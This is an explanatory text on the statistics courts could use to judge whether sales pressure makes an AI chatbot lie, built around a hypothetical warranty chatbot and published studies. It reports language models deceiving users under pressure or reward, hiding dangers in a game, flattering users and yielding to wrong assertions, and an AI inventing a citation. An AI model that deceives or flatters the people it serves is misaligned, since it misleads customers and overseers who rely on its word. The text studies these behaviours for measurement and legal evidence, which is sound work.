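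The rule gives contradictory answers when applied to the chatbot. Selection is a good outcome for a job applicant, so the closest equivalent for a customer is a true answer. The chatbot told the truth 83% of the time under pressure and 92% of the time without it, a ratio of 0.90. That is well above 0.80, so the retailer passes. If the plaintiff compares falsehoods instead, the rates are 17% and 8%. The lower rate is 47% of the higher one, well below the 80% threshold, so the retailer fails.

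Under the version that favours the retailer, the falsehood rate could also rise from 8% to 26% before the rule flagged anything. With a truth rate of 92% in the neutral condition, the ratio falls below 0.80 only when the truth rate under pressure drops below 73.6%. The rule was written for selection rates, and a court has little reason to apply it to rare errors.

### A doubling of the risk

In toxic-tort cases, plaintiffs must show that a drug or chemical more likely than not caused their own illness. Some courts ask whether the exposure more than doubled the risk. According to a passage quoted by the legal blog Schachtman Law, a relative risk above 2 means that more than half of the cases among exposed people are attributable to the exposure. The blog's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists decisions that adopt this threshold, including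 *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), a breast-implant case in which a federal court in New York held that epidemiological evidence is sufficient only if it shows a relative risk above 2. Other courts are more flexible, such as the New Jersey Supreme Court, which in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992) treated a relative risk of 2 as one piece of evidence instead of a strict requirement.

The formula for the share of cases due to the exposure is

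excess share = (ratio − 1) ÷ ratio

For the warranty chatbot, the formula gives (2.125 − 1) ÷ 2.125, or about 53%. The chatbot stated 34 falsehoods under pressure and 16 without it, so 18 of the 34, the same 53%, are above the baseline. On this reasoning, a customer who heard a falsehood from the chatbot under its sales instructions could argue that the instructions more likely than not caused it.

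A plaintiff might prefer a figure of 71%, because the chatbot told the truth in the neutral condition in 24 of the 34 scenarios that came out false under pressure. But six scenarios changed in the opposite direction, and if those changes were noise, about six of the 24 probably were too. Removing them leaves 18 again. This correction assumes that pressure never prevents a falsehood. If the sales target made the chatbot more careful in a few of the scenarios, pressure caused more than 53% of the falsehoods, so the assumption favours the retailer.

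The formula also assumes that the customer's conversation resembled the 200 scenarios averaged to get the 53%, and this assumption is much more open to attack. Pressure might triple falsehoods about water damage but have no effect on those about repair times. The 53% would then not apply to a customer who complained about repair times.

The ratio is also uncertain. Its interval of 1.3 to 3.4 corresponds to an excess share of about 25% to 70%. If the true ratio were exactly 2, a test of this size would produce a ratio of 2.1 or more about 40% of the time. With two fewer falsehoods under pressure, 32 instead of 34, the measured ratio would have been exactly 2.0. Grading errors alone could change the ratio by more than that. With the fairly good grader in the earlier example, the measured rates would be 11.8% and 19.45%, a ratio of about 1.65. An expert who didn't correct for the grader's errors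 would put the same chatbot well below the threshold.

Pressure tests have one advantage over the studies for which courts developed this rule. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that most epidemiological studies are observational because researchers can't ethically expose people to suspected poisons. People who took a drug may differ from those who didn't in ways that affect their health. Testers can put the same chatbot through the same scenario with and without the sales target, so those differences don't arise.

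According to Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), the epidemiology chapter of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* warned that a doubling of risk does not give a reliable probability of causation when an exposure only brings on a disease sooner. The post disagrees because researchers can calculate the relative risk within specific time windows. A long chat could raise the same problem. A sales target might lead the chatbot to misstate the warranty in its second reply when it would have done so in its tenth anyway, and a test that ran to the tenth reply would find no difference in whether the falsehood appeared. Recording the reply in which each falsehood first appears would show the difference in timing.

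The doubling rule also applies only to whether the pressure caused this customer's falsehood. A plaintiff trying to show that the retailer knew its instructions made the chatbot less truthful doesn't need a ratio above 2. A reliable rise in the falsehood rate from 8% to 12%, repeated over thousands of conversations and recorded in the company's own test reports, could support that claim, even though the ratio is only 1.5.

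### No bright line

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court declined to require statistical significance in a securities-fraud case. Investors had sued Matrixx for not disclosing reports that some users of its cold remedy, Zicam, lost their sense of smell. Matrixx argued that the reports could not matter to a reasonable investor unless they showed a statistically significant risk. The Court unanimously disagreed, partly because doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant.

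The decision helps plaintiffs less than they might hope, because it concerned what a company has to tell its investors, and the investors didn't have to prove that Zicam caused the loss of smell. The Court also held that the mere existence of such reports would not be enough. The closest parallel in the warranty case is what the retailer knew. If its engineers ran a small pressure test, found a 10-point rise with a p-value of 0.12, and dropped the matter, the result could still be relevant to whether the company was reckless, even though it wasn't statistically significant.

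Whether courts should insist on the 5% level is an old dispute. Kaye (1990), in *Improving Legal Statistics*, discussed authors who would give statistical evidence no weight unless it met that level, and doubted that they would convince everyone that the convention suits the law. The 2025 guide by Kaye and Stern calls the 5% and 1% levels "simply common conventions", but notes that some judges have cited statisticians' criticism of rigid thresholds as a reason to admit results with p-values of 7%, 19% and, in a passing remark, 50%. Kaye and Stern reply that large p-values mean the results are not reliable evidence for the claim, and that very large ones bear on admissibility as well as weight.

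### Statistical and practical significance

Kaye and Stern separate statistical significance from practical significance, which depends on whether a difference is big enough to matter. They imagine a company that hires 52% of its male applicants and 49% of its female applicants. With enough applicants, an expert could calculate a p-value small enough to rule out chance, but the gap would still be 3 points.

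Courts have applied the distinction in several areas. In *Apsley v. Boeing* (2012), the plaintiffs lost on summary judgment despite a reported p-value of 1 in 50,000 for the hiring of older workers, because the shortfall was only about 50 people out of nearly 7,300. In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), a voting-rights case, the Supreme Court quoted the manual on this point. But in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit held that employees alleging disparate impact can make their initial case with statistically significant evidence even if they fail to show practical significance.

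Whether a change is negligible depends on context. Kaye and Stern note that half a percentage point of a large corporation's revenue could matter a great deal in a damages calculation. If a very large test shows that the sales target raises a chatbot's falsehood rate from 8% to 8.3%, the change is almost irrelevant for one customer, since only about 4% of the falsehoods under pressure are beyond those expected at the baseline rate. But for a regulator looking at a chatbot that handles 10 million conversations a year, it means 30,000 extra false answers.

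Before anyone runs the test, the sides should therefore agree on the **smallest effect of interest**, meaning the smallest change that would matter to the question in dispute. Otherwise, whatever rise the test shows, the plaintiff will call it important and the retailer will disagree.

### How a company can show that pressure has no meaningful effect

As the 50-scenario example showed, a non-significant result from a small test proves very little. Kaye and Stern accept that finding no effect can be persuasive when the study had a good chance of detecting a meaningful one, but the expert still has to show how large an effect the data rule out.

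Equivalence testing reverses the usual statistical burden. The usual null hypothesis is that pressure makes no difference. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that pressure makes a difference at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, and the company has to produce data that reject it. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one against a rise of that size and one against a fall. At the 5% level, it gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those two limits.

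Suppose the parties agree that a change of less than 3 points in either direction doesn't matter. The table gives four possible results.

| Scenarios | Turned false / turned true under pressure | Rise | p-value for "no difference" | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11 / 9 | 1 point | 0.82 | −2.7 to 4.7 | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 55 / 45 | 1 point | 0.37 | −0.6 to 2.6 | No meaningful effect |
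| 10,000 | 550 / 450 | 1 point | 0.002 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Real, but too small to matter |
| 200 | 24 / 6 | 9 points | 0.0014 | 4.6 to 13.4 | Meaningful effect |

The data in the top row are compatible with a rise of more than 4 points, even though a retailer that ran this test could report "no significant difference, p = 0.82". The larger test in the second row supports the retailer's claim. The effect in the third row is statistically significant but below the 3-point limit for an effect that matters, so the plaintiff and the retailer would be disputing whether that limit was right.

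The limit is the easiest part of an equivalence test to abuse. If the retailer's expert chose 10 points after seeing the data, the inconclusive result in the top row would count as proof of equivalence. A limit in points also allows a larger relative change when the baseline is low. A rise of just under 3 points is modest for a chatbot that errs half the time, but it would nearly quadruple the falsehoods of one that errs 1% of the time. When the baseline is low, the parties should also set a limit on the ratio of the two error rates.

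A bad test also makes equivalence easier to reach. If the grader misses most falsehoods, or the pressure prompt is too mild to affect any model, the two conditions will look alike. The company can address this by adding a condition that openly orders the chatbot to lie. If the grader records a large rise in falsehoods there and none under the sales target, the test can evidently detect falsehoods, though the company must still show that its sales target was realistic.

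### SWE-DeceptionBench

*SWE-DeceptionBench*, published in October 2026, shows how far these measures can diverge on real data. Its active-deception tasks contain impossible demands, such as proof after a few days of testing that a program has no defects. The model deceives if it recognises that the demand is impossible and still presents it as achievable. In the passive-deception tasks, the user openly asks for help misleading someone else, for example by writing a report that a failed software deployment succeeded. The seven models each handled 60 scenarios of each kind in both English and Chinese, giving 840 answers for each kind of deception in each condition.

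The researchers compared the neutral, reward and pressure conditions in pairs using McNemar's exact test. They applied the Holm correction, which makes significance harder to reach when a study runs several comparisons. All three differences in active deception remained significant, with the largest corrected p-value at 0.00017. Because the same scenarios recur across models and languages, the researchers also repeatedly resampled whole scenarios at random to check whether a few of them drove the result, and found the same pattern.

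Pressure raised active deception from 49.9% to 68.5%. That 18.6-point increase is twice the warranty chatbot's, but the rate rose by a factor of only 1.37. About 27% of the active deception under pressure was above the baseline. A court that required a doubling of the risk would therefore reject an effect that is larger in percentage points and more certain than the one in the warranty case.

Individual models also differed widely from the average. GPT-5.5's deception rate rose from 2.5% in the neutral condition to 55.0% under pressure, a ratio of 22, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 3.3% to 1.7%. GLM-5.2's rate fell from 62.5% to 49.2% when it was offered a reward. A jury could therefore learn very little from evidence about language models in general about the particular model the retailer used.

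Passive deception showed no significant change under pressure, with a smallest corrected p-value of 0.095. The researchers ran no equivalence test, so this result would be weak support for a defendant's claim that pressure doesn't affect a model's willingness to help with deception. GPT-5.5's passive deception rose from 44.2% to 58.3% under pressure, while Qwen3.7-Max's fell from 56.7% to 47.5%, so the two changes largely cancelled out in the average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 had neutral rates of 98.3% and 99.2%, which left them almost no room to rise.

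A cross-examiner would also question the grading. The grader, another language model, agreed with human labels on 46 of 50 active-deception answers. But it read the user's original request with each answer, so it could see whether the request contained a reward or a threat. Regrading the answers with the rewards and threats hidden would show whether seeing them affected the 18.6-point rise. This exposure is unlikely to explain a jump as large as GPT-5.5's.

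## How many scenarios and runs are needed

Once the parties agree on the smallest effect of interest, an expert can calculate how many scenarios a test needs to detect it, and should do so before collecting any data.

### Comparing two rates

The calculation is easiest when the testers use different scenarios in the two conditions, so that nothing is matched. Call the falsehood rate p₁ in the neutral condition and p₂ under pressure, and suppose each condition has n independent answers. The standard error of the measured difference is then

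√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n)

For significance at the 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences scatter around the true one, so if the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test would reach significance only about half the time. To reach it 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

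n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For a rise from 10% to 20%, n is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 196 answers per condition. Most software uses a slightly fuller formula that adds two or three answers, as in this table.

| Neutral rate | Rate under pressure | Rise | Answers needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 199 |
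| 10% | 15% | 5 points | 686 |
| 8% | 17% | 9 points | 211 |
| 2% | 4% | 2 points | 1,141 |
| 50% | 57% | 7 points | 796 |

Halving the rise to be detected from 10 points to 5 more than triples the number of answers needed. That number also depends on the baseline. The falsehood rate doubles in both the first and fourth rows, but testing the chatbot that rarely errs takes nearly six times as many answers. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does this arithmetic for AI tests, so an expert has little excuse for skipping it.

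The last row comes from Klem and Peters (2026), *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, which tested whether four chatbots flatter users more on their public websites than through the interface that programmers use. Before starting, Klem and Peters calculated that they needed 796 answers per condition to tell 50% from 57%. The calculation assumed independent answers, but the same prompts would recur in every condition, so they treated the figure as a rough guide and used 1,000 prompts.

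Even 1,000 was barely enough for the smaller differences. Klem and Peters submitted every prompt to the websites three times. The gap between the website and the programmers' interface in how often Gemini accepted the user's own account of a situation was 5.2, 3.0 and 5.2 points. After a correction for the number of tests, only the first and third gaps were significant.

### What matched pairs save

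In a matched-pairs test, the number of scenarios needed depends on how many of them change between conditions:

scenarios = 7.85 × (share that change − rise²) ÷ rise²

In the warranty test, 30 of the 200 scenarios changed, or 15%, and the rise was 9 percentage points. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0081) ÷ 0.0081, or about 140 scenarios. The exact form of McNemar's test requires closer to 160. Without pairing, the expert would have to write about 210 scenarios for each condition, or 420 in all.

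Pairing saves less if the answers are noisy. If the answer changed in only 9% of scenarios, about 80 scenarios would be enough to detect the same 9-point rise. If it changed in 25%, the test would need about 235, and the chatbot would have to give more answers in total than in an unpaired test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expects pairing to help in most comparisons between models, because models tend to find the same questions hard. In his example, where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third.

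Detecting small effects still takes many scenarios. If the smallest effect of interest is 3 points and 10% of scenarios change, the formula gives about 860. Under his own assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

The same formula also gives the smallest rise that a finished test had a good chance of detecting. With 200 scenarios, the warranty test had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 7.5 points. With 50 scenarios, it would have had the same chance only if the rise were about 15 points. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, reports this minimum detectable effect instead of power calculated from the observed result, because the latter adds nothing to the p-value. An expert who uses the observed effect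 to claim that a non-significant test "had only 20% power" is therefore restating the p-value.

### Why ten runs of one scenario are not ten scenarios

Running the same scenario ten times adds little to running it once, because a chatbot that misreads the clause on cracked screens will probably misread it in most of the ten runs. An expert will still be tempted to write 100 scenarios, run each one ten times and report 1,000 answers, because writing 860 scenarios, each with a checked fact, is slow, while rerunning one takes very little effort.

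The moral-judgment part of Klem and Peters' study shows how similar repeated runs can be. They gave each chatbot 1,000 conflicts, told once from each side, and recorded whether it took the user's side both times. On the websites they ran the whole test three times, and the three results agreed in 91.4% of cases. Independent results with the same overall rates would have agreed about a third of the time.

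The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how alike runs of the same scenario are. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of total variance that lies between groups. Here the groups are scenarios, and the rest of the variance lies between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, two runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of two different scenarios, and if ρ is 1, all runs of a scenario give the same result.

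Suppose each scenario has m runs and each answer has variance σ². The variance of the sum of the m answers is the m separate variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of runs:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the scenario's average:

(σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the answers were independent, their variance would be σ² ÷ m. Similarity between runs multiplies that variance by the term in square brackets, called the **design effect**, which the statistician Leslie Kish described for surveys in 1965. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

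With 100 scenarios, 10 runs of each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 1,000 answers therefore give as much information about the falsehood rate as 1,000 ÷ 5.5, or about 180, independent answers. An expert who treats all 1,000 as independent will report a standard error that is too small by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3. However many runs an expert adds, each scenario can contribute no more than 1 ÷ ρ, or two, independent answers, so 100 scenarios can never be worth more than 200.

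Two recent studies measured the design effect in their own data. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention by name, used 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, gave the same 350 prompts to eight model versions under three sets of safety instructions.

| | Answers | Answers per prompt | ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
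|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hypothetical warranty test** | 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 |
| *Who Gets Named* | 2,400 | 20 | 0.258 | 5.90 | 407 |
| *The Granularity Gap* | 8,830 | about 25 | 0.171 | 5.15 | about 1,716 |

The Gemini researchers calculated their confidence intervals as if all 8,830 answers were independent, and they acknowledge that this made the intervals about 2.3 times too narrow. Their main findings survived a reanalysis by prompt. A borderline result of 3.3 standard errors would not, because dividing it by 2.3 leaves about 1.4.

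Repeated grading has the same limit. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same items ten times each. On one benchmark, the correlation between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten judgments carried about as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. An expert's testimony that the grader "checked every answer ten times" therefore adds very little evidence.

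### Applying the correction to a paired test

An expert can also get the design effect wrong by using the wrong correlation. A pressure test measures the difference between two conditions, and some of what makes runs alike cancels out of that difference. If a chatbot misstates the clause on cracked screens in every run, with or without a sales target, that scenario raises ρ for the answers but adds nothing to the rise. The relevant ρ, which the code-editing study uses, is the share of the variance in the *paired differences* that lies between scenarios. If it were 0.1, the 1,000 pairs of runs would be worth about 530 independent pairs. A retailer's expert who instead divided the 1,000 pairs by 5.5 would make the plaintiff's evidence look much weaker than it is.

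Testers can avoid the problem by treating the scenario as the unit of analysis. For each scenario, they average the ten runs in each condition and subtract one average from the other, then analyse the 100 differences. Miller recommends calculating the standard error in this way, across question-level averages.

A more general remedy, used in *SWE-DeceptionBench*, is to resample whole scenarios, which statisticians call a cluster bootstrap. A computer draws 100 scenarios at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each scenario keeps all its runs from both conditions. The computer calculates the rise in this new set, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Resampling single answers would ignore the dependence among runs of the same scenario.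 In *Who Gets Named*, that would have made the intervals too narrow by about a third.

The resampled units have to be independent of each other. If an expert writes 20 scenarios about water damage that differ only in the customer's name and the phone's colour, they form one group. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

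Resampling also needs enough representative scenarios. Kaye and Stern cite a 2021 ruling in litigation over a data breach at the restaurant chain Sonic. A federal court in Ohio excluded a bootstrap estimate of more than $76 million in losses because the sample was small and unrepresentative. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 groups for the usual correction of standard errors. It notes that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate can have a rate of 8 to 12%.

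### How many runs, and at what setting

Repeated runs still help because they reduce the noise within each scenario. In one of Miller's examples, which corresponds to a ρ of one third, two runs per question cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. In another, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten in each condition lowers the minimum detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5. By the same formula, an unlimited number of runs would lower it only to about 6.6. After a handful of runs per scenario, new scenarios are a better use of the budget than more runs.

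A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks its words. Some testers try to remove the noise by setting it to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose a chatbot answers a yes-or-no warranty question falsely 30% of the time at its normal temperature. At zero it would always give the true answer, because that is the more likely one, and a retailer could report a perfect score for a chatbot that misinforms three customers in ten. If the chatbot were wrong 60% of the time, the same change would make it wrong every time. Answers can still vary at temperature zero. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at that setting produced 80 different texts.

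### Rare falsehoods

Suppose the retailer's expert gets 300 independent answers from the chatbot and finds no falsehoods. If the true rate of falsehoods were 1%, the chance of 300 true answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The result therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of answers tested, all of them true. If the chatbot answers 100,000 warranty questions a year, finding no falsehoods in 300 answers is compatible with up to about 1,000 false answers a year.

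In an example from Kaye and Stern, firearms examiners compared 45 pairs of cartridge cases from different guns and never wrongly matched a pair, but their true error rate could still have been as high as 6.5%.

The upper limit is higher when the answers aren't independent. If the 300 answers came from 30 scenarios with ten runs each and a ρ of 0.5, they would be worth about 55 independent answers, and the upper limit would be about 5%. The expert would have to estimate ρ from another test, because it can't be estimated from one with no falsehoods. GPT-5.5's true rate could also be above zero despite its score of 0.0% in KnownLieBench. The score comes from at most 64 customers who were owed something, each simulated at three levels of trust. The upper limit is about 1.5% if all 192 chats were independent and about 4.6% if the three chats with each customer always had the same outcome.

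Reports of rare events should also state what they count. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines a published safety test in which 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, produced a flagged result, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were bad. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there were 4 to 20 bad responses, and the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. A customer receives one response to a prompt, so a court would need the rate per response.

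### What 30 or 49 runs can show

In *Four Bridges* (2026), Casey, Simeone and colleagues had AI models play a game in which four players choose among four rooms. Three rooms hold food, which is worth more to a player who doesn't share it, and the fourth is a "death room" that costs points. Only one player knows which room is the death room, and nobody tells it to deceive the others. Each of eight models played this informed role 49 times. *Four Bridges* counts silence as deception, so its deception rates include more than false statements.

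| | Deceptive runs out of 49 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 3 | 6% | 2–17% |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 24 | 49% | 36–63% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 29 | 59% | 45–72% |
| **GLM-5.2** | 38 | 78% | 64–87% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 49 | 100% | 93–100% |

Forty-nine runs are enough to distinguish GPT-5.6 Terra from Claude Opus 5, but too few to distinguish Claude Sonnet 5 from the models on either side of it in the table. Reliably distinguishing 49% from 59% would take about 390 runs of each model. With 49 runs per condition and rates near 50%, a change must be at least about 28 points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance.

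In the second result, Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 100% to 76% when the researchers told the informed player that the death room was permanently fatal. Every other model stayed within ten points of its earlier rate, but for models in the middle of the range, the test would usually have missed a real change of ten points. In another variation, where every player knew that somebody was informed, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to 0%, a drop that a far smaller test would have caught.

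*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) used only 30 runs for each combination of conditions. Each run gave a language model one of four summaries of a study's results and one of four instructions, which ranged from a neutral request to a demand for "brutally critical" analysis. This made 16 combinations and 480 answers. When the summary showed a real effect, the model wrongly cast doubt on it in 29 of 30 answers under the "brutally critical" instruction and in none under the neutral one.

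Thirty runs are ample for a gap that large, but the paper's p-value of 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹⁵ is far too small. Balani and Panda treated the neutral error rate as if they knew it exactly, although 30 neutral answers without an error are compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%. Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both groups, gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The conclusion is the same here, but it can change when the gap is small. For a summary showing good evidence of no effect, their test found a significant shift although the largest change was from 0 of 30 answers to 2 of 30, which has a p-value of 0.49 under Fisher's test.

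All 30 runs in each combination also used the same summary, so they are strong evidence about how the model handles that summary but weak evidence about how it would handle others. With only one summary of each kind, nobody can estimate how much the result varies between summaries, and so nobody can correct for the design effect. A plaintiff's expert who runs one warranty question 500 times has the same problem. How many kinds of pressure to test is a separate question that more runs also don't settle.

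### How a court chose a sample size

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), had to decide how many records of real conversations a company must hand over. Music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics and wanted users' prompts and the answers of its chatbot, Claude, that related to lyrics. The court had already ruled that a "statistically significant sample" would be proportionate. (Kaye and Stern object to that phrase, since findings can be significant but samples can't.)

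The parties agreed on a 95% confidence level and an expected prevalence of 0.00006, or 6 relevant records in every 100,000, but Anthropic proposed a 25% margin of error and the publishers proposed 5%. At the hearing, the experts' acceptable ranges overlapped from 10% to 25%. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen settled on about 11.3% and ordered 5 million prompt-output pairs.

The standard formula for estimating a single rate reproduces that number, provided the margin is a percentage of the prevalence. With prevalence p and relative margin r,

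n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × r²)

which gives 3.84 ÷ (0.00006 × 0.113²), or about 5.0 million.

| Margin of error | Pairs needed | Relevant pairs expected |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (Anthropic) | 1.0 million | about 61 |
| 11.3% (the court) | 5.0 million | about 300 |
| 5% (the publishers) | 25.6 million | about 1,540 |

The last column shows why a sample of 5 million pairs gives only moderate precision. The estimate depends on the pairs that involve lyrics, and there are only about 300 of them. The standard error of a count of 300 is roughly its square root, 17.3, and 1.96 times that is 34, or 11.3% of 300.

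The judge also required half the pairs to come from the weeks before the lawsuit, between 22 September and 18 October 2023, and half from the following five months, with random selection within each period. For either period alone, the expected count is 150 and the margin about 16%. The judge also considered the credibility of Anthropic's expert, which had suffered because her declaration cited an article under a title and authors that Claude had invented when Anthropic's lawyers used it to format citations. The same order dealt with a dispute over test prompts that the publishers had not disclosed.

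Unlike the *Concord* sample, a constructed pressure test can't estimate how often something happens in real use, however large the test is, because its falsehood rate depends on which scenarios the expert chose to write. Kaye and Stern write that a larger sample "provides no protection against bias".

To estimate how many customers heard a falsehood, the plaintiff would ask for a random sample of real warranty conversations and have people check them against the warranty terms. If about 2% contained a falsehood, roughly 3,000 conversations would be enough to estimate the rate to within half a percentage point. But that sample couldn't show that the sales target caused the falsehoods, because the records contain no matching conversation in which the same customer asked the same question and the AI had no sales target.

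## Whether the effect holds across wordings and framings

All 200 scenarios in the warranty test contain the same paragraph about the sales target. More scenarios or repeated runs would measure that paragraph's effect more precisely. But the customer's lawyers want to prove the wider claim that the chatbot tends to mislead customers when a sale is at stake, however the retailer words the target. The retailer will reply that the expert has shown only the effect of one odd paragraph.

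Experimental psychologists call this problem the "fixed-effect fallacy", a term that *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies to AI testing. A researcher tests people on a handful of words or pictures, then analyses the results as if no others existed. The researcher therefore attributes variation caused by the choice of material to something else, which can make an effect look larger than it is.

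*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. An expert in the warranty case should likewise say whether the 9-point rise describes one paragraph or sales targets in general, because the second claim is much more uncertain.

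### Paraphrase controls

A paraphrase control measures how much the falsehood rate changes when only the wording differs. The testers write, say, 20 versions of the neutral instructions with the same meaning and run the same 200 scenarios with each. Then they check where the 17% rate under the sales target falls among the 20 resulting rates.

If the neutral versions give rates between 5% and 11%, none comes close to the 17% measured with the sales paragraph. Chance alone could produce a spread that wide, since a true rate of 8% measured on 200 answers has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the neutral versions give rates between 2% and 19%, the sales paragraph's 17% is unremarkable, even though the original matched-pairs test gave a p-value of 0.0014.

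If the sales target made no difference, the paragraph containing it would be one more wording, with a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of having the highest of the 21 rates. So 20 neutral versions are barely enough for a one-sided rank test at the 5% level.

Rewording the pressure paragraph as well is more efficient. With four neutral and four pressure versions, there are 70 ways to choose which four have the highest rates. If the target made no difference, the four pressure versions would have the four highest rates only one time in 70, or 1.4%. This design uses eight prompts instead of 21 and also shows whether the effect depends on one phrase in the pressure paragraph. It doesn't replace the controls for role-play and implied orders, because four versions of "do whatever it takes" all imply the same order.

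### Checking that rewordings keep their meaning

Either side can dispute a paraphrase control by saying that the rewording changed the meaning. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a usable standard. Versions count as equivalent only if they have the same task, content inserted into the prompt, answer format, requested level of reasoning and scoring method. A version that adds "answer briefly" fails because a short answer leaves less room for both errors and corrections.

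Reworded sales instructions also need a check that the stakes haven't changed. People who don't know the test results can read each version and write down what it requires, what it permits, and what happens if the chatbot fails. If "the branch closes" has become "the branch may struggle", the lists will differ and the testers should discard that version. Wu and colleagues made this task easier by separating the facts from the question. A language model randomly rephrased each of their 1,000 questions while the list of facts stayed the same word for word, and every tested model received the same rephrased set.

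The grader can also create an apparent wording effect. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of how models respond to assertive users, notes that phrasing can interact with rigid answer matching. If one version of the warranty prompt leads the chatbot to write "You're covered" and another "Yes", a program that looks only for "yes" will report different rates for answers that mean the same thing.

### How much wording matters in practice

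Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent measurement in *Talked Out of the Truth*. They asked five models questions about images, such as what time a clock showed. They then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, this time with the user asserting a wrong answer, and recorded how often the model adopted it. The user applied one of five kinds of pressure, each in four wordings.

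| Share of answers that adopted the user's error | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain statement** | 62.5% | 47.3% | 68.3% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| **Claimed expertise** | 47.9% | 52.1% | 47.9% | 36.4% | 46.1% |
| **Claimed consensus** | 43.1% | 25.5% | 35.9% | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| **Stated certainty** | 26.1% | 33.9% | 35.6% | 35.3% | 32.7% |
| **Stated belief** | 32.5% | 25.0% | 24.6% | 29.2% | 27.8% |

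In the first row, "It's" and "The correct answer is", each followed by the same wrong answer, differ by 21 points. Some rewordings of the other kinds did change the meaning a little, as "Most people who have looked at this" is a weaker claim than "Everyone I have consulted". But "Everyone else I've asked" is almost the same claim as "Everyone I have consulted" and scored 17.6 points lower.

Islam and colleagues calculated that the spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between wordings of one kind, on the log-odds scale. The kind of pressure therefore mattered more than the wording, but not overwhelmingly. With only the first wording, stated belief looks stronger than stated certainty, by 32.5% to 26.1%. Averaged over four wordings, the order reverses, and the analysis can't reliably distinguish the two. Plain statements worked best in three of the four wordings and on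 average.

Islam and colleagues did not ask the neutral version a second time, so some of the changed answers would have changed without pressure. This inflates every number in the table but barely affects the comparison between wordings.

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine models the same personal dilemmas and opinions in eight versions, one neutral and the others with added features such as confidence, distress or a request for reassurance. Their sensitivity score is the share of the 28 pairs of versions in which the model's verdict differs. A model that sides with the user in all eight versions scores zero, so the score separates instability from a high baseline rate of agreement. A plaintiff should not present a high score as proof of a response to pressure, because the score counts changes in both directions. The plaintiff would need to show the direction of the changes.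 Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made models more agreeable, while an instruction to judge independently tended to make them less so.

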